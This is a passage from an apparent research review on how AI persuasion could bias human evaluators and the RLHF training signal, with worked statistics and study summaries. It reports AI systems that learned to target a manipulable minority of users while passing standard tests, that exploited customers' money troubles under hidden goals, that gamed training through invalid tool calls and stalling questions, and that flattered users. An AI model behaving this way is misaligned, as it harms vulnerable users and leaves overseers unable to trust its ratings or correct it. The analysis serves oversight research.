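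Unlike ordinary users, evaluators also have instructions to be critical. The experiments with warnings suggest that this helps, provided the instructions mention persuasion as well as mistakes. But participants in those experiments received the warning just before a single conversation. An evaluator might read the guidelines once and then work for months, growing more used to the system. Nobody has tested how long a warning's effect lasts under those conditions.

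Tomaino's results suggest that evaluators who chat with a model before rating it may be more receptive than those who compare two finished answers, unless their task is to challenge the model. Evaluators comparing finished answers cannot reply to what they read, and the AI lost its advantage over a human when people could not reply.

Detection also has different effects depending on who notices the bias. A user who notices it may leave, but that does not change the model. An evaluator who notices it can give the answer a lower mark, and training then makes such answers rarer. This protects against clumsy persuasion, but not against persuasion that evaluators miss. As training removes the obvious attempts, the ones that remain will tend to be harder to spot.

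Developers don't have to rely on evaluators to notice covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could give different versions of a system the same prompts and compare the replies. This should catch a chatbot that keeps bringing up UBI, but one that only selects which true facts to include would be harder to catch, because two honest answers to the same question can also include different facts.

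## Are some people much easier to move than others?

The effects described so far are averages over hundreds or thousands of people. An average can be small even if a few people change their minds completely, and those few matter if a system can learn to recognise them. There are signs that people differ in this way, but the clearest evidence that training exploits the difference comes from simulated users.

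### How an average hides a minority

Suppose an AI moves one person in 50 by 40 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.8 points, too small for most experiments to detect. The spread of answers would barely increase either. If the control group's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard deviation in the group exposed to the AI would be about 25.6, provided that susceptible people start with the same range of views as everyone else.

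A larger minority who move a lot is easier to detect. If one person in ten moved by 80 points, the SD would rise from 25 to about 35. An unusually wide spread in the persuaded group is therefore a sign that some people move much further than others.

Individual changes are harder to interpret. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal that was either good for the user or harmful, such as encouraging risky investments. In others it had no hidden goal. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The median change was close to zero, but the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points.

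This could mean that most people barely moved while a few moved a long way. But people also give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice. If ratings have a standard deviation of s and the first and second ratings have a correlation of r, the changes will have a standard deviation of

s × √(2(1 − r))

without any persuasion at all. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations with AI, the correlation in the control group was 0.94. With s between 25 and 30 points, that gives changes with an SD of 9 to 10 points, less than half of what Shen and colleagues found. With a correlation of 0.7 it gives 19 to 23 points, which would explain everything. Their statements were rather vague ("AI can provide emotional or mental health support"), so people's answers may well have been less stable. Shen and colleagues had no group that simply answered twice,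 because even their comparison groups talked with the AI about the subject.

### Why apparent subgroups are often noise

To find out who is easier to persuade, researchers usually compare groups, such as young and old or trusting and sceptical people. If they test 20 traits that have nothing to do with persuasion, each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant. With 58 such traits, the chance is 95%.

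Real differences are also hard to detect, because an experiment just large enough to show that an AI persuades people is much too small to show whom it persuades most. When researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the difference between their persuasion effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Researchers therefore need four times as many participants to detect a difference as large as the overall effect as they need to detect the overall effect itself, and 16 times as many to detect a difference half that size.

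The limits of the rating scale can make one group seem harder to persuade than another when both are equally receptive. Someone whose agreement starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, while someone who starts at 60 can rise by 40, so a group that starts closer to the AI's position has less room to move. This may partly explain why the AIs in the American election experiment mostly moved supporters of the other candidate.

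Regression to the mean has a similar effect. An extreme first answer is often partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. With an average of 50 and a correlation of 0.7 between the two answers, people who first answer 90 will average 78 the second time, a fall of 12 points that has nothing to do with the AI. A control group with the same starting answers would reveal this by falling back too. For the same reason, moving a lot in one conversation doesn't prove that someone is susceptible. Some of the people who moved most were, but others just happened to give a low answer first and a high one afterwards.

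### Trust and personality

Talk2AI, an Italian project, looked for susceptible people by having the same participants talk to an AI once a week for four weeks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, and *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyses them. Each of the 770 participants discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with one of four models, keeping the same subject and model throughout. They wrote at least 50 words about their view, and the AI had instructions to point out fallacies in it. After ten exchanges they rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

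Most people who began strongly convinced stayed that way for all four weeks. Reports of changed opinions varied more. People reported more change if they trusted AI more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or had a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking hard). Trust in AI was the strongest predictor. People with a higher need for cognition may pay more attention to arguments and find more in them to accept, though one might expect careful thinkers to resist persuasion.

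The paper's title overstates the evidence. Talk2AI had no control group, and participants rated for themselves how much they had changed. An agreeable person may say out of politeness that a conversation influenced them, and someone who trusts AI may credit it with a change that would have happened anyway. Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge that this rating is closer to a feeling of having been influenced than to a lasting change of belief. The participants were also an unusual group, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations. The analysis started with 58 candidate predictors, so some may have stood out by chance, though this is less likely because two different statistical methods picked out many of the same ones.

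With one of those methods, the measured traits and features of the conversations together accounted for 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Adding a separate baseline for each person raised this to 55%. So some people consistently reported more change than others from week to week, mostly for reasons the questionnaires did not capture. Some of this difference may be real susceptibility, and some may reflect a habit of choosing high numbers.

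Other experiments give less support to personal characteristics as predictors. *Train Yourself as an LLM* recorded whether an AI persuaded people and found no link with their experience of AI. Each extra point on its measure of "persuasion experience" went with 26% higher odds of being persuaded, but this was one of several background variables, so the link could be due to chance.

Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each participant's change of belief from the conversation and the starting rating. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding a profile of the participant's age, income, personality scores and moral values raised one model's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and made almost no difference to the other three. The profiles did little to help predict who would move, perhaps because the conversations already revealed whatever was useful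 in them or because the models were poor at using them.

The largest trials also found broadly similar effects across groups. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over human experts held in 45 of 49 subgroups. Coppock and his co-authors found little sign that campaign advertisements worked better on some kinds of voters than others. In the British experiments with more than 42,000 people, telling the AI about the participant added less than 1 percentage point to its effect.

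These results make it unlikely that age, sex or party predicts who is easy to persuade. They cannot rule out a small susceptible minority spread evenly across those groups, because it would raise every group's average by the same small amount. The weak benefit of using personal details shows that the same arguments tend to work on most people, but not that everyone is equally persuadable.

### Vulnerable people in real conversations

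Paid volunteers may include few of the people most at risk. Velez and colleagues found hints of a larger effect among heavy users of their chatbot, and a study of ordinary conversations offers clearer evidence of risk among users in distress.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They found that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, mostly because the AI endorsed what users already believed. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief.

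The rates were much higher for some people and subjects. Moderate or severe potential for harm was more common among users who were more vulnerable or more dependent on the AI. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis.

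This does not prove that vulnerable people are easier to persuade. The same AI judged both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm from the same transcript, so signs of a crisis may have made it more likely to see harm as well. Distressed people also talk more about relationships, where the rates are high anyway. Each transcript covers only one conversation, so Sharma and colleagues could not track anyone's beliefs afterward.

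The feedback data bear more directly on training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Conversations that showed users acting against their own values received a smaller share, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. A system trained directly on these ratings could learn to do more of what misled people without their noticing.

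But training does not have to use raw user ratings. In a separate test with 360 invented conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a reward model of the kind used to train Claude to choose among up to 32 possible replies. Having more replies to choose from did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The reward model scored such replies lower than users' ratings would suggest, but choosing by its scores did not reliably avoid them.

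### Can training find the susceptible people?

The main test of this comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In the relevant experiment, the users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs again.

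A small share of the simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot therapist encouraged their urge, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The background text for the first group hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the text for the others described them as independent. The model produced varied replies, and repeated rounds of training made the well-rated ones more common. The researchers did not tell it to treat the two groups differently.

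Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the users were not described as gullible, because the model could learn to use other cues. Training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because those tests contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

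Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a different task, where the chatbot had been lying about failed travel bookings, training on the filtered data led it to talk users out of booking instead.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to single out a manipulable minority of users without anyone intending it. But it doesn't show how common such people are, or whether they would be as easy to identify among real users, who don't come with a clear description of their character and give less consistent ratings. The models were also small by today's standards, although larger Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour too when all the users were manipulable.

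In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models would use customers' troubles against them. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one example, a customer said that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no hidden goal, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

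Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. To check that the models were responding to the trouble itself, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with one saying the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine open models, this exploitation rose by 6.7 percentage points when customers mentioned distress and by 10.4 when they mentioned money trouble. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know it well, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so a capable model does not have to behave this way.

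These models got their goal from an instruction rather than from training, and the customers were invented. Current models can recognise and use some signs of vulnerability, and real users' ratings sometimes favour harmful conversations. But nobody seems to have shown a model learning from real users' ratings to target susceptible users.

### How many susceptible evaluators would it take?

Imagine that evaluators compare an honest answer with a persuasive but worse one. Of the careful evaluators, 60% prefer the honest answer. A share s of the whole pool is susceptible and always picks the persuasive one. The honest answer then gets

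0.6 × (1 − s)

of the votes. With no susceptible evaluators it gets 60%, and with 10% of them it gets 54%. It loses its majority once s exceeds one-sixth.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the honest answer's lead in the reward model's scores falls from 0.41 when no evaluators are susceptible to 0.16 when 10% are. The lead therefore shrinks by more than half well before most evaluators prefer the other answer, and a small advantage of that answer, such as a friendlier tone, could outweigh what remains.

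The threshold depends on how clearly careful evaluators can see which answer is better:

| Careful evaluators who prefer the honest answer | Susceptible share at which it loses its majority |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

A small minority therefore matters most on difficult questions, where careful people disagree. The example also makes the extreme assumption that susceptible evaluators never choose the honest answer. If they chose it one time in five, the threshold in the 60% case would rise from 17% to 25%.

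All this assumes that the model gives everyone the same kind of answer. Suppose a persuasive answer gains g points of reward from each susceptible evaluator and loses l points from each of the others. If the model cannot tell them apart, persuasion pays only when

s × g > (1 − s) × l.

If a model tries to persuade every evaluator, and the gains and losses are equal, it benefits only when more than half the pool is susceptible. But a model that recognises susceptible evaluators can persuade them and answer everyone else honestly. It then gains s × g and loses nothing, so it benefits however small s is. That is why 2% was enough in the experiment with simulated users.

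Anonymity removes most of this advantage, since a model can't target an evaluator it knows nothing about. Evaluators who write their own questions or chat with the model lose some of that protection.

Random assignment also helps when susceptible evaluators are concentrated in one subject. Suppose 30 of 1,000 evaluators are susceptible, and ten of those 30 are among the 50 who judge all the legal questions. Then only 3% of all evaluators are susceptible, but 20% of those judging legal questions are, which is enough for the honest answer to lose in the example above. The model wouldn't have to identify anyone, since it could choose which kind of answer to give based on the subject of the question. If the developer shared legal questions randomly among all 1,000 evaluators, the honest answer would keep about 58% of the votes. But a smaller share of the people judging those questions would know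 any law, so the developer would have to weigh this protection against the loss of expertise.

Neither safeguard works for feedback from ordinary users. They rate replies to their own messages, and a chatbot that has access to their earlier conversations may have a lot of information about them.

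## Can a change of mind that lasts minutes corrupt a training signal?

Even an easily swayed evaluator may return to their old opinion within a few months, but by then training may already have used the choice they made minutes after reading the answers.

### Why the label outlives the opinion

Suppose an AI system has written two answers to the same prompt, one honest and one persuasive but worse. Training then goes like this:

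1. An evaluator reads both answers and, a few minutes later, picks the persuasive one.
2. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice.
3. Days or weeks later, the developer uses the stored choices to train the AI.
4. Meanwhile, the evaluator's opinion drifts back to where it started.

If an evaluator later changes their mind, the stored choice stays the same, and the developer would have to ask again to find out. Wenbin Wu, who ran the experiment with secretly swapped choices, notes that standard RLHF has no step for correcting labels afterwards. Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

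Persuasion that fades over weeks can therefore still distort fast correction, meaning the labels people give within minutes of reading an output. To leave those labels unaffected, it would have to wear off between reading and choosing, which is when experiments find its largest effects.

Some developers also train so quickly that a persuasive effect would have little time to fade before the next version is in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Those reactions usually arrive within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace it could release 144 versions in a month, which is how long the British experiments waited before measuring how much of a conversation's effect remained. Programmers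 may be harder to mislead than someone judging an essay, because they can often see whether code works.

### A worked example

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what a temporary effect does to the labels. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier version by exp(r_A) gives

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the honest answer leads by 0.4, about 60% of evaluators prefer it. Now suppose the other answer's persuasive style temporarily adds 0.8 to its score in the evaluators' eyes. The honest answer then trails by 0.4, and its share falls to 40%.

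More labels do not fix this. With N independent labels, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 10,000 labels and a share of 40%, that is about 0.5 percentage points, so the developer can be fairly sure the true share is between 39% and 41%. A million labels would cut the error to 0.05 points. The developer would then know very precisely what evaluators prefer just after reading a persuasive answer, but not what they prefer once its effect has faded, which is what the developer needs to know.

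An AI's effect on its evaluators might fade as its effect on political opinions did. In British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. In a later contest they ran between AI and human experts, 14% remained after five to ten months.

| When evaluators judge | Push remaining | Honest answer's lead | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any persuasion | 0 | 0.40 | 60% |
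| Minutes after reading | 0.80 | −0.40 | 40% |
| A month later, without rereading | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Five to ten months later, without rereading | 0.11 | 0.29 | 57% |

By the last row, most evaluators would choose the honest answer again. But still only 40% of the stored labels favor it, so a reward model fitted to them scores the persuasive answer 0.4 higher.

The push of 0.8 is illustrative and fairly strong, since it would make the persuasive answer win 69% of comparisons against an equally good rival. A push of 0.2 would halve the honest answer's lead but still leave it with 55% of the votes. Researchers have measured how often people misjudge answers when an AI argues for the wrong one, but no study converts a shift in attitude into a number of flipped labels. The conversion is not obvious, because someone can become 13 points more favourable to a policy and still choose the same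 answer, while a slight nudge can decide a close comparison.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the nearest direct evidence that AI can change the labels people record. In the study, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags that GPT-4 or Llama had suggested. These workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly, and they felt more confident in their work, although they were no faster. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to grade the AI's own tagging, its measured performance rose.

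The suggestions were tags without arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuasion itself. The task was also subjective, and the altered labels were not necessarily worse. Still, the AI influenced the standard the researchers then used to judge it, and the influence had to last only as long as it took to tag a quotation.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors it keeps

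Many of evaluators' mistakes do little harm because they point in different directions and roughly cancel over thousands of labels. One person is tired and picks the shorter answer, while another misreads the question. If a persuasive style pushes most evaluators the same way, the errors it causes don't cancel.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe this distinction for evaluators who work under stress. Suppose people normally choose an answer with probability p₀, and a temporary state of mind changes that probability by δ. If a share f of all labels comes from people in that state, the average becomes

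p₀ + f × δ.

Collecting more labels reduces the random error around this average but does not change f × δ. In the example above, δ is −20 percentage points. If a quarter of the labels came from people influenced by the persuasive answer, the honest answer's share would fall from 60% to 55%.

People who work for the same contractor, with the same instructions and material, may also make correlated choices, which makes a large dataset less informative than it looks. If evaluators work in groups of n, each person gives one label, and choices within a group have a correlation of ρ, dividing the number of labels by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent labels. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. The standard error in the example would then be 2.2 percentage points, not the 0.5 that a developer who assumed independence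 would calculate. The honest answer's 40% would still be clearly below half.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a way to test it. Nobody has measured the correlation among evaluators who label for RLHF, and the values in their paper are illustrations. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on stress being the cause, and it applies equally to an opinion that lasts ten minutes.

### How training enlarges a shared bias

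A small bias in a reward model can produce a large bias in the system trained on it. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the optimization pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small β keeps the system close to its original behaviour.

Suppose a system gives only two answers, equally often, and β is 10. If a bias makes evaluators choose one answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, the reward model scores that answer 0.12 higher. Training then multiplies the answer's odds by exp(1.2), or about 3.3, so the system gives it 77% of the time. In the worked example, where the persuasive answer wins 60% of the labels and scores 0.4 higher, the same training raises its share to 98%.

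Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the same mathematics covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including a persuasive style. Training makes the trait more common exactly when

average of exp(βr) with the trait > average of exp(βr) without it,

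where both averages are over the answers the system would have given before this training. Under light optimization the condition becomes simpler, and it is enough to compare the average scores of the two kinds of answer. How much the behaviour changes also depends on how mixed it was to begin with. A system that almost never agrees with false beliefs gives training little to amplify.

The difference in scores comes from the evaluators. For a pair in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, let p be the chance that evaluators pick the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model scores agreement higher on average when the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) over all such pairs is positive.

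Agreement can win most of the votes and still become rarer under light optimization. Suppose an agreeing answer's chance of winning, p, is 60% in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the falsehood is blatant. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all votes, yet the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) is about −0.09, so light optimization makes agreement slightly rarer. A few cases that evaluators judge almost unanimously can therefore outweigh many mild mistakes. This is somewhat reassuring if an AI's persuasion works only on close calls, provided that the training data also include cases where it fails badly.

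The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, training that reaches the exact optimum, and evaluators who choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If evaluators follow the formula only approximately, the conclusion is certain only when the bias is larger than the resulting errors. Under strong optimization, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change.

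Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on those questions. It became less common on the others, which were the majority, so optimization made the system more honest there.

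### The optimist's best reply

Even if brief persuasion corrupts some labels, developers can also correct AI systems in ways other than training on labels. They can revise their guidelines, investigate complaints, and retrain or withdraw models. These corrections happen weeks or months later, when most of the persuasion should have worn off, and they can draw on people who never read the persuasive answers. Storing the labels even helps, because a developer who suspects that some are bad can inspect them and train again without them.

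In that case a brief change of mind would do only temporary damage, provided that someone notices the error before it causes much harm and the people making the slow decisions have had time to recover.

### Who notices the error?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

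Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The decision to launch was slow, and the people who made it had been warned. They still got it wrong because they relied on users' immediate reactions. Slow correction offers independent protection only if the people responsible do not treat fast feedback as the best evidence available.

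Correction worked well once the update was in general use. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and by Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. But this flattery was conspicuous, and millions of people could see it. We also have no evidence that the update changed anyone's beliefs, so the case is evidence about how a developer notices a bad reward signal, not about how persuasion fades.

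A subtler error could last longer, because Wu found that corrupted labels barely change a reward model's score on the usual accuracy check. Statistical tests could detect the damage, but they required several trained models or one known to be clean, and developers normally have neither. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more harm when Wu chose the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. Persuasion is presumably most likely to change an evaluator's choice on those same pairs.

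Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of preference data. The bug went unnoticed for months after the data's release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about training on live users, because those users are trying to get work done and will object if a trick gets in the way. They describe two tricks that Composer learned. It deliberately made invalid requests to its software tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples instead of counting them as failures. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught the second trick through monitoring and changed its training to stop both. A fall in the rate of edits is easy to recognize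 as a problem, but an AI that persuades people its answers are good raises its approval rate, which looks like an improvement.

### Does new exposure renew the effect?

The retention figures mostly measure how much of a single conversation's effect remains, but evaluators come back the next day and see more answers. Even if each persuasive answer shifts an evaluator by 0.8 and the shift is gone by evening, the evaluator labels the answer right after reading it. Every label therefore reflects the full shift, and the effect can corrupt the labels without building up over time.

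For slow correction, it matters more whether the effect builds up. If a share q of the effect survives until the next exposure, and each exposure adds the same amount to what is left, the total approaches 1/(1 − q) times the effect of a single exposure. That is twice the effect if half survives and ten times if nine-tenths survives.

The available evidence doesn't support the idea that these effects simply add up. In the eight-week UBI experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them did not change their views more. But the chatbot's brief remarks had little effect to begin with, so the effects of stronger persuasion might still add up.

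Trust may grow even if opinions don't keep changing. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people told the chatbot more about themselves as they came to feel closer to it, though it's unclear from the study whether one caused the other. A manager who uses a system every day for other work is in a similar position. The manager may decide on the system's future only hours after last relying on its advice, even if months have passed since they read a particular answer.

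OpenAI's attempt to withdraw GPT-4o shows what can happen when people who can influence a decision about an AI system are still using it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X, by 381 accounts, from the days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. OpenAI restored the model within days.

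*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after its first attempt. In the meantime, OpenAI had named less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

The protesters also had ordinary reasons to object. Many had built their work around GPT-4o, found its successor worse, or resented losing a choice they had paid for. Lai does not suggest that the model persuaded anyone to defend it, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. But the delay shows a weakness in the optimist's reply. People who have never used a system can judge it without having been influenced by it, but they have little reason to campaign for its withdrawal, which regular users may have strong reasons to oppose.

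### Asking again, or asking someone else

The obvious remedy is to wait and then have the same evaluators relabel a sample of the pairs. The sample can be small. In the worked example, the honest answer's share rises from 40% to 57% over several months, and relabelling 500 of the 10,000 pairs would be enough to detect a change that large.

People contradict themselves even when nobody is persuading them, so a changed label is weak evidence of persuasion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an evaluator who had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A developer would also have to relabel pairs without a persuasive answer, and check whether labels changed more in the pairs with one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including a small number of repeated items as a routine check,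 but they note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used datasets.

The more serious problem is that evaluators usually have to reread the two answers before judging them again. Rereading exposes them to the same arguments, which may persuade them as much as they did the first time. The later rows of the table apply only if rereading does not renew the effect. Waiting helps most when evaluators have learned something in the meantime, such as whether the advice turned out well.

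Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the value of that kind of information. They trained one version of a shopping assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A larger language model gave the ratings in both cases. Two hundred people then each used one of the two assistants to shop for a product that had to meet a certain requirement, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

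| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source of the outcome. An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen. The assistant can influence that expectation, but it cannot change a product's actual features, such as a television's resolution. The simulated outcome does not have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the model that produces it is not given what the assistant told the customer.

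The second rating followed soon after the first, so the study shows the benefit of knowing the outcome, not of waiting. Its task also had a clear result, which people don't have when they judge a summary of a political dispute or a plan whose consequences will take years to appear.

Fresh evaluators face much the same problem as returning ones. They haven't built up trust in the system or attachment to it over months, but they must still read the persuasive answer to label it. If the answer sways most first-time readers, a new group will reproduce the 40%. New evaluators help more when they have other information, for instance from checking the claims against independent sources before reading the AI's case for them.

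Separate evaluators may also help when the bias comes from the evaluator's own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic systems when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, because these people tend to reward agreement with their own mistakes. Evaluators who did not write the prompts would share fewer of those mistakes. The conjecture is untested, and separate evaluators would not help with a misconception that most of the evaluator pool holds.

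## How often do people judge wrongly when an AI argues for the wrong answer?

Evaluators often face questions that have a right answer, such as whether a program works or a summary matches its source. On these questions, researchers can count how often people choose wrongly because an AI argued for the wrong answer, which is close to counting bad labels. They can't do this when someone changes their view on nuclear power, because no one can check whether the change was a mistake.

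### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader would argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

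A second study used DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Persuader | Quiz taken alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised the share of wrong answers from about 30% to 45% when it argued for them, roughly twice the increase that paid humans achieved. Most answers were still correct, but these models are old by current standards.

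The quiz also gives a rough check on the earlier worked example, which assumed that a persuasive style adds 0.8 to the score evaluators give an answer. If a share p of people choose the right answer, its Bradley-Terry lead is ln(p/(1 − p)). Claude's arguments for the wrong answer reduced that lead by about 0.65, from 0.86 to 0.20, and DeepSeek's reduced it by 0.80, from 1.11 to 0.31. The assumed value was therefore realistic for a conversation in which nobody defends the right answer, but an evaluator comparing two answers will often see the right one as well.

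DeepSeek did better than human persuaders only when it argued for the wrong answer, with no clear advantage when it argued for the right one or across all the questions together. People followed its wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. This comparison is less secure than Claude's because the human persuaders came from the first study.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's smaller lead was gone by then. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). They seem to have used what they already knew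 to judge how far to trust it, but Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

### An adviser that keeps being wrong

Evaluators might stop trusting a system that keeps making mistakes as they gain experience of it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

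The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, when the adviser was an AI:

| Fifth question | Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Always right | 67% | 38% |
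| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The upper rows come from two separate experiments and do not all represent errors. The adviser was sometimes right on the last question, and about 40% of these unsure participants would have switched by chance.

The lower rows are more worrying. They come from a single experiment in which Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The adviser always argued for a wrong answer, and the students had been 95% sure of the right one on average, so every switch was a mistake. Only about 3% would have switched by chance. Without feedback, 48% switched even though the adviser had already been wrong four times in a row, compared with 38% for a reliable adviser. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that students had learned to distrust the unreliable adviser.

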